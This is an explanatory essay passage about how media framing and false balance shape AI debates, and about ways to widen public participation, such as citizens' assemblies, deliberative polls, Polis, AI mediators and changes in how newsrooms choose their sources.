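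Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, argue that attention and framing help determine where an issue is decided and by whom. If a genetically modified crop is seen as a technical matter, a regulator's scientists can settle it. Once people see it as a question of ethics or ownership, legislators, farmers and churches can also claim a say. Training AI on artists' work can likewise be seen as a technical achievement or as a dispute over who owns the pictures.

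### When more voices make the news less accurate

Climate change is the standard example of *false balance*, presenting two sides as equals when the evidence strongly favours one. About 97% of climate scientists accept that people are warming the planet. The formula for the effective number of voices, applied to shares of opinion instead of attention, gives 1 / (0.97² + 0.03²), or about 1.06 positions among climate scientists. An article that quotes one scientist from each side raises the number to 2, which makes it more diverse but a worse picture of what scientists think.

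*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared how often 386 prominent climate contrarians and the 386 most-cited climate scientists appeared in about 100,000 English-language media articles published up to 2016. It also compared the 224 contrarians who had published at least one climate paper with the 224 most-cited scientists.

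| | Contrarians | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in all media, 386 people each | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| Articles in 30 mainstream outlets, 386 each | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| Articles in all media, 224 each | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| Articles in 30 mainstream outlets, 224 each | 1,619 | 2,235 |
| Citations of their climate papers, 224 each | 130,833 | 992,206 |

Overall, contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than scientists, but this lead came from blogs and smaller sites. In mainstream outlets, the two full groups appeared in almost the same number of articles. Among people who had published research, scientists appeared in 38% more mainstream articles than contrarians, but other researchers had cited the scientists 7.6 times as often.

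The totals are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers chose the two groups differently. They took contrarians from lists of conference speakers, a contrarian report's lead authors and a website that tracks climate disinformation, so many were already active in public debate. They chose scientists only by citations, and many highly cited scientists rarely talk to reporters. Petersen and colleagues acknowledged in a 2020 addendum that it would be circular to use these groups to show that contrarians get more coverage. The totals also include every mention, even critical ones. The study's better evidence is that the two groups got nearly equal coverage in the mainstream press despite a huge gap in scientific standing.

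False balance also seems to arise mostly across articles rather than within them. In a closer reading of 2,256 articles from six outlets, typically only about 7% featured members of both groups. A reader could therefore get a balanced impression from a newspaper even if none of its articles were balanced.

### How well do these cases fit AI?

The fibre boom has the most in common with AI investment. Until the end of 1994, the US government funded the internet's backbone and measured its traffic precisely. The false claim about traffic spread after private companies took over and stopped sharing their figures. AI companies publish their capital expenditure, but no public body measures how much of the resulting computing power goes to paying customers. A technical advance could also create a glut, as better equipment did with fibre. If new methods let each chip do 100 times as much work, demand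 would have to grow enormously to keep the data centres busy.

AI companies have far more revenue than internet providers had in 2000. Coffman and Odlyzko put total American revenue from internet connections that year at under $25 billion, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached a combined annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026. That makes it much harder to argue that demand is imaginary, but it doesn't rule out overbuilding. The railway company Brontë invested in had real passengers and paid a 10% dividend for some years before its shares collapsed.

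People can test some claims about what AI does by using it. Anybody can ask a chatbot to write a letter and judge the result, whereas hardly anyone could inspect a gene laboratory or an internet backbone. But users can't tell from their own conversations whether the industry will fill its data centres, just as a passenger on a crowded train in 1845 couldn't tell whether the next 4,000 miles of track would be profitable.

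AI is also unusual because its developers warn of disaster. UUNET's engineering motto was "If you aren't scared, you don't understand", but O'Dell meant that keeping up with growth would be hard. Biotechnology offers a closer precedent. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with combined genes, and most of the work resumed only after scientists agreed on safety rules at a 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California. These biologists worked mainly at universities, before there was much of an industry to protect, whereas AI laboratories already had one when they ignored the 2023 pause letter.

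The climate comparison is useful only for some AI questions. Experts broadly agree about the cause of global warming, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so an article that quotes both is not falsely balanced. An article would be falsely balanced if it gave equal space to someone who denied a well-established finding about AI. Citation counts are also a worse guide to expertise on AI's social effects than on the climate. A much-cited computer scientist may know less than an illustrator about how image generators have affected illustrators' work.

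## How could more people take part in the debate?

Illustrators, nurses and people who live beside data centres know things about AI that the field's leaders don't, but reporters rarely interview them. Governments, universities and AI companies have tried to hear from such people directly. Their methods differ mainly in who takes part, how much participants learn before giving their opinions, and whether anyone has promised to act on those opinions.

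### A citizens' assembly, step by step

A *citizens' assembly* is a group chosen by lot to reflect the population, which hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. Organisers often call a smaller one a citizens' jury. In November 2025, EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows how recruitment changed the group at each stage:

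| Stage | People | With a university-level education | At 8–10 on a left–right scale of 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 7,000 | | |
| Answered a survey on AI | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Volunteered for all four days | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

Switzerland's statistical office drew the addresses at random. The organisers then held a lottery among the volunteers, weighted to favour people of underrepresented ages, sexes, education levels and political views. This corrected some of the imbalance, but it couldn't bring in the 97% of invited people who hadn't volunteered.

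On the first day, members agreed on rules for discussion, heard a lecture on how AI works and talked with two members of parliament. On the second day, they questioned more experts, wrote down their concerns in small groups and sorted them into eight clusters. On the third day, they narrowed these to five issues. On the last day, they drafted proposals, edited them together and voted on which to keep. The 20 final proposals included a federal AI office, a label for human-made work, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

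Before the assembly, survey respondents chose up to two aims for Swiss AI policy, and only 9% of their answers were about preventing unemployment and supporting workers. But the assembly made work one of its five issues. Members may have come to take job losses more seriously, or a list of five may have had room for a subject that few people would put in their top two.

After a well-run assembly, a public body says which proposals it accepts and why. The *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes assemblies, treats acting on the results as a separate stage that organisers must plan for. EPFL offered its proposals as material for political debate, but no authority had committed to answering them.

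### Open meetings and selected samples

Denmark began using a similar method for new technologies in 1987. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament created, brought together a panel of about 15 laypeople for each *consensus conference*. The panel spent two weekends learning about the subject and writing their own questions, which they put to experts at a public meeting lasting several days. They then wrote a joint report, in which the experts could correct only factual errors. After the first conference, on gene technology, parliament excluded research on animals from its first biotechnology programme. Politicians may have paid attention partly because the board belonged to parliament. A later parliament ended the board's public status, and it is now an independent foundation.

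Britain tried something much more open in 2003. Before deciding whether to allow commercial genetically modified (GM) crops, the government sponsored a debate called *GM Nation?*. Anyone could attend one of roughly 675 meetings or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 questionnaires came back. The organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue. These recruits met in small groups, spent two weeks learning more about the issue, and met again.

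More than half of the questionnaires came from people who never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. Independent evaluators surveyed a representative sample and found that only a little over a third opposed GM food, while a similar share were neither for nor against it. The questions were different, but the size of the gap suggests that the open debate attracted people who already had strong views. The 77 recruits were less hostile at first but grew more worried as they learned more. The open meetings therefore probably exaggerated how many people opposed GM crops, but the worries raised there were not confined to activists.

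In 2004, the government approved one GM maize with conditions, and its maker abandoned it within weeks.

California's 2026 exercise on AI combined open recruitment with a lottery. From 7 May, any resident could sign up online, describe how AI affected their work and the economy, and suggest what the government should do (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). The state then planned to choose interested participants by lottery for small online discussions (California Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you*). Unlike the Swiss lottery, this one could only choose from people who had found the website themselves.

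Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that over 2,700 people took part. That is a large number for a government exercise on AI, but only about one in 15,000 Californians. Although the state asked about jobs and the economy, the three themes with the most support were holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026).

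Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable", which leaves them a lot of freedom. The October announcement links the exercise to laws such as SB 53, but Newsom signed that law in 2025, before the exercise began. His term ends in January 2027, so the next governor will largely decide whether the report has any effect.

### Deliberative polls

A *deliberative poll* surveys a random sample of people before and after they study and discuss an issue. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988. Participants first answer a questionnaire and read briefing papers that people on different sides have checked. They talk in small groups with a moderator, agree on questions and put them to experts who disagree with one another. Finally, they answer the questionnaire again in private. They don't have to reach agreement or write recommendations,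 which reduces the pressure to go along with the group.

News during the project might change everyone's opinions, so researchers often also survey a control group that doesn't take part:

Effect of deliberation = change among participants − change in the control group

If support for a law rises by 12 points among participants and by 3 points in the control group, the estimated effect is 9 points.

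In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* used this design to test opinion on Colorado's AI law, which covers software that helps make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, healthcare and housing. The national poll had 202 participants and a control group of 273, and a separate Colorado poll had 52 participants and a control group of 67. With groups this size, the final answers of participants and controls would have to differ by about 9 percentage points nationally, or 18 in Colorado, for researchers to be fairly confident that the difference wasn't due to chance. Researchers can detect smaller changes by comparing each person's answers before and after deliberation, but the Colorado group was still too small to measure subtle ones.

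AI companies have paid for larger polls. Meta's first, on behaviour in virtual worlds, had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries, according to Stanford CDDRL, the university centre that houses the lab. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes Meta's 2023 poll on chatbots, which had about 1,500 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US. Majorities accepted chatbots that imitate people, as long as users know they are talking to a machine.

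Several companies now take part in a joint forum on AI agents, and a larger round of the forum followed in 2026. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute says the forum lets companies develop products that respond to public opinion. This is narrower than asking the public whether companies should build those products at all.

### Polis and the search for agreement

Polis is free software for mapping opinions online. An organiser posts a question and a few starting statements. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each statement and can add their own, but they can't reply to one another, so nobody can start an argument. The software puts people who vote alike into groups. It then looks for statements that every group supports, which it scores roughly like this:

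Group consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B × …

Suppose group A has 800 people and group B has 200:

| | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Group consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Statement 2 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

Statement 1 would win an ordinary vote, but Statement 2 gets a much higher consensus score. Scoring by consensus stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one, but it can also favour bland statements. Unlike an assembly, Polis gives people no evidence to study unless the organiser adds some.

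Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis in 2023 for an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas matched those in Anthropic's own constitution. A small model trained on the public version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic did not adopt the whole public constitution, but it later added a principle on disability rights from the project to Claude's constitution.

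In the same year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence AI's behaviour. The teams built prototypes, and OpenAI kept the final say over its models.

### Can an AI mediator help people agree?

In October 2024, Google DeepMind researchers reported on an AI mediator named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people each wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statements. The participants then wrote criticisms, and the system revised the statement.

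Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together after the discussion, including in a later test with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so the experiment doesn't show that AI is better than a skilled facilitator. The system didn't check facts, so a group could have agreed on a false statement.

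Later research found that people may not want this kind of help from AI. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans and found that they were less willing to join AI-assisted discussions than ones run by people. They also expected the AI-assisted discussions to be worse. Both effects were stronger among people who already disliked AI. An assembly on AI that relied on an AI mediator might therefore put off many of the sceptics it needs.

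In another experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals one to one with six leading language models instead of in groups. Their opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of people in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. This may be because both groups learned similar facts and arguments. But a model can also persuade people without making them think harder, and the similar shifts in opinion don't show which happened.

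Officials already use AI to sort comments. In an earlier California exercise, more than 1,450 state employees submitted over 2,500 ideas, which the state condensed into 10 themes and 65 subthemes. The California Office of Data and Innovation recorded its instructions to the language model and the model's version, so auditors can repeat the analysis. Few governments may be ready to do even this. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation properly.

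AI could also take over work that benefits the people who do it. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* compares skills such as listening and weighing evidence to muscles that weaken without use. Discussions about AI have a further problem, because the few companies being discussed also build most of the best models. An organiser who uses one of these models to summarise complaints about its maker should at least have people check the summary.

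### Data centres and the gains from AI

People have more opportunities to influence data centres than AI models, because developers need land, power and often local permission. *A Question of Fit* (Kassir, 2026) explains why residents still tend to join the discussion too late. Developers use non-disclosure agreements, hard-to-trace ownership and fast approvals, and old industrial zoning may let them build with little review. Once developers have permission and a promise of electricity, the community has much less bargaining power. Kassir recommends that towns settle their priorities before a developer arrives.

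Residents of Great Falls, Montana, met in small groups in February 2026 to discuss data centers, after a developer had apparently withdrawn a proposal. They talked about water, energy, noise and light, and what they would need before supporting a project (Wylie, 2026, *Great Falls residents discuss data centers*). Anyone interested could presumably attend, so the meeting was better for identifying people's concerns than for measuring how common they were.

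Two organisations have used juries to discuss AI. In India, the Digital Empowerment Foundation supplemented its jury with discussions among farmers, community health workers and village council members in two places (*Citizen Jury Presentation*, 2026). In Ireland, 48 young people sat on six juries, each examining a different AI issue. They wanted to keep a moratorium on new data centres until safeguards such as renewable power and sustainable cooling were in place, according to the National Youth Council of Ireland's *NYCI AI Youth Juries Report* (2026). If the juries were equal in size, only about eight people examined the environment in depth.

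These recommendations were more useful to a planner than a simple vote because the Irish jurors listed conditions that a developer could meet. The American ballot measures of November 2026 showed that voters rejected data centres, but not what would have changed their minds.

There is less deliberation about who should receive the money AI makes. For *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people around the world about sharing AI wealth, in the eighth of a series of online dialogues. American proposals already include OpenAI's idea of a public fund that gives every citizen a stake in AI companies, and Alex Bores's proposed dividend for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The fund would also give the public a reason to want AI companies' shares to rise, which an assembly could usefully examine.

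The ninth dialogue had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that it is not a nationally representative poll. About 37% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives.

### Who controls the exercise?

A sponsor can shape the result by choosing the question. "How should Switzerland regulate AI?" and "How can Switzerland lead in AI?" would produce different discussions even with the same 40 people. Danish panels reduced this problem by writing their own questions, and Californians partly ignored the question they were given.

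Participants sometimes say things a sponsor might not want to hear. A body that includes industry and patient groups organised a 2024 Irish jury on AI in healthcare. The jury's 24 members called AI a "defining opportunity" but also demanded strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

The Swiss assembly is a more awkward case because it asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL, its host, as one possible recipient. It also mentioned Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped to build, and an EPFL professor had covered Swiss AI projects in the opening lecture. Members may have supported this funding without EPFL's influence, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. Still, an assembly that might recommend money for universities would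 be more convincing if a university didn't run it.

Experts may influence the members of a citizens' jury more than the members influence one another. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer measured jurors' opinions at several points during a jury held in Australia in 2000 about a rainforest road. They found that most of the change came while jurors were gathering information, before their formal discussions. The jury had only 12 members, but the finding suggests that organisers should choose witnesses as carefully as participants.

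Members of the Swiss assembly viewed AI more favourably by the end, while the British recruits in 2003 became more worried about GM crops, so learning about a technology evidently doesn't always make people like it. The Swiss assembly had no control group, so some of the change in its members' views could have happened anyway. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people can't easily notice when an argument has been left out. Organisers could test whether the choice of experts steers members by running two assemblies on the same question with different experts.

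Volunteers also differ from everyone else in ways that age and education don't capture. Someone who gives up two weekends to discuss AI is probably unusually interested in it. EPFL asked people how they felt about AI but did not use the answers in its lottery. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, chose members so that their level of concern about climate change matched the public's. AI assemblies could easily do the same.

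In 2026, the University of Edinburgh invited 99 people to a one-day "stakeholder assembly", which is quicker to organise than a representative assembly but hears mainly from people already involved. That group itself recommended a citizens' assembly, according to the university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

### Do governments listen, and what does it cost?

Some governments have acted on participants' recommendations. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, the government called a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed. In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and put about 450 of the volunteers into online discussion groups about deepfakes and fraudulent advertisements. Moreira and colleagues mention these discussions as an example of deliberation that goes deeper than a survey. Months later,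 Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to check who was paying for advertisements, as participants had wanted. The government already wanted to reduce online fraud, so the discussions may have strengthened its plan instead of creating it.

A politician who promises too much can leave participants more cynical than if nobody had consulted them. The usual example is France's 2019–20 citizens' convention on climate. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. When the members met again to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

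Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI has twice recommended a national citizens' assembly. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that this was one of 85 recommendations in the committee's first report. The committee repeated it in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government can ignore the committee's recommendation, and it could just as easily ignore those of an assembly.

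Organisers of AI exercises rarely publish costs, but earlier ones give an idea of the range:

| Exercise | Approximate cost | People reached | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GM Nation?* (2003) | £500,000 | 37,000 questionnaires | £14 |
| Climate Assembly UK (2020) | £520,000 | 108 members | £4,800 |
| French climate convention (2019–20) | €5.4m | 150 members | €36,000 |

Deliberation costs far more per person than an open consultation, because members need travel, accommodation, childcare and pay for many days. But even the French convention cost less than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026.

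In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to help slow dangerous development. Independence would protect the assembly from sponsors' influence, but no one would be obliged to carry out its decisions. AI laboratories could ignore 1,000 randomly chosen people as easily as they ignored the 2023 pause letter, unless a government acted on the assembly's advice.

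*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that ordinary people in an assembly can develop good norms on safety and responsibility, but should not diagnose a technical incident, which needs specialists, speed and sometimes secrecy. A citizens' jury could decide how much risk of a power cut is acceptable in return for a data centre, but engineers would have to estimate the risk.

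In 2019, two British juries with 36 members in total compared AI systems that were accurate but couldn't explain their decisions with systems that were easier to understand but made more mistakes. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes but gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. The country's data protection regulator, which had helped to commission the juries, used the results in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

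### Changing who gets quoted

Assemblies meet only occasionally, but journalists publish every day and could hear from more people if they changed the habit of relying on familiar sources. The simplest way to start is to count the sources they use. A British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute that their outlet tracked the gender of its sources, because "you always end up going back to certain people".

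The BBC has tested this on a larger scale. In 2017, one of its news programmes started recording the gender of the contributors it could choose, not counting people it had to include, such as the prime minister. Women's share rose quickly, from 39% to 50% in four months, and hundreds of other teams later adopted the method, which takes a few minutes a day. Those teams volunteered and there was no control group, so they may have been keen enough to improve anyway.

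A newsroom could record sources' industry ties in the same way. Reporters could also use the counts to see which change would matter most. If one person supplies 30% of a newspaper's AI quotations and thousands of others each supply a tiny share of the rest, the effective number of voices is about 11. Halving that person's share raises it to about 44, whereas adding a few rarely quoted people hardly changes it. Editors would still have to judge what each source knows, or they could create false balance.

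Newspapers could state a speaker's financial interests beside a quotation, but disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain and colleagues asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and listeners did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Company heads may not react like those advisers, because they speak to the public whether or not a newspaper mentions their shares.

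Readers may also discount good evidence too much. In a 2012 experiment, American doctors trusted descriptions of well-designed drug trials less if a company had paid for the trials. But in the experiment on AI and the environment by Brodeur and his co-authors, changing the speaker made almost no difference to readers. A short note such as "Huang owns a large stake in Nvidia" might therefore do little, but researchers could easily test this by showing people the same AI article with and without the note.

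*Independent experts* need money, time and access to models before they can check a company's claims. According to *The AI stories we tell* (2026), Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, says reporters often use "AI" without explaining which technology they mean, and that this vagueness benefits powerful companies. The centre trains reporters on AI, which helps them ask better questions, but only someone with access to a model can verify the answers.

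A project on the 2020 American election shows the limits of access that a company controls. Meta let outside academics design studies of Facebook and Instagram and publish the results without its approval. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew more than the academics did about what the academics could ask for. In 2024, hundreds of AI researchers asked companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who tested models for flaws in good faith. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have gone further by supporting employee-level access for evaluators, but an evaluator whom a company chooses and pays could still lose that access after an unwelcome report.

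*Publishing forecast records* would let readers see how often a speaker has been right. Todd's review and AI Forecast Ledger are early attempts. Newspapers could make predictions easier to score by asking each forecaster they interview for a date and a probability. Many would refuse, and the article could mention that.

There is some evidence that scrutiny makes prominent people more careful. Before the 2012 American elections, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen state legislators in nine states, warning them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. These legislators were less likely than others to have their accuracy publicly challenged, although such challenges were rare in every group. Nobody has run the same test on AI executives, who face investors and customers instead of voters. A newspaper could run it cheaply. It could tell a random half of the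 executives it covers that it will publish their forecasting record every year, then check whether their next predictions are more precise than the other half's.
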